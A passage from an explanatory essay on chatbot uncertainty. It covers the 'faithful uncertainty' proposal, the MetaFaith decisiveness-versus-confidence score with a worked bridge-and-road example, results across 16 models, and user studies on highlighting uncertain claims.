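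Many chatbot answers have no natural range either. A model can give a range for a city's population, but not for who wrote a play. Trust is also only part of what an answer needs to spread. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's relays, percentages disappeared almost as fast as hedges did, so the next summary may drop a range even if readers accept it.

### Doubt only where it belongs

A model can also state most of an answer plainly and express doubt only about the part it is unsure of. Yona and colleagues argue for this because users can't tell which claims a model doubts if it hedges everything. Their aim, which they call faithful uncertainty, is for the wording of each claim to reflect how likely the model is to give the same answer if asked again.

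Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured this with a score for each response:

F = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |d_n − c_n|

N is the number of claims in the response, and d_n is how decisive claim n sounds, from 0 to 1. The model's own confidence in the claim, c_n, is the share of its answers that supported the claim when it was asked the same question 20 more times. A score of 1 means the wording matched the model's confidence for every claim.

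In the earlier example of the bridge and the road, suppose 19 of the 20 repeated answers agree that the bridge is safe (0.95), and 12 agree that the road beyond it is open (0.60). If the model states both claims flatly, with a decisiveness of 1 each, it scores 1 − (0.05 + 0.40)/2, or about 0.78. If it hedges both at 0.60, it scores about 0.83. If it states flatly that the bridge is safe and hedges only the claim about the road, at 0.60, it scores about 0.98.

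Liu and colleagues tested 16 models and found that they mostly did badly, even when asked to express uncertainty. Prompts that made a model reflect on its own confidence improved the scores by up to 61 per cent. Human judges chose answers written with these prompts over those from a simpler request for uncertainty 83 per cent of the time. This suggests that well-placed doubt need not put readers off, but the judges were comparing two ways of hedging, so the result doesn't show how either would do against a confident, unhedged answer in a feed.

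This approach targets calibration more directly than the others here, but it calibrates to the model's consistency rather than to the truth. A model that repeats the same myth in all 20 answers gets a perfect score for stating it as fact. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can remove them.

People may also misread the marks. Warren and colleagues describe one study in which an answer was easier to check, and trust increased, when its parts were highlighted according to how factual they were. In another, highlighting the uncertain parts made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones. Villavicencio and colleagues' highlighting, by contrast, increased agreement. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked its answer. Marking one doubtful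 claim could make such a reader trust the unmarked claims more, even when they are wrong.

Hedges may survive retelling better when they appear only where there is real doubt, though nobody has tested this yet. A driver who hears "the bridge is probably safe and the road is probably open" can drop both hedges without noticing. If the driver hears instead that the bridge is safe but the road may be closed, the doubt is the part that affects the journey, and leaving it out removes the reason for passing the message on.
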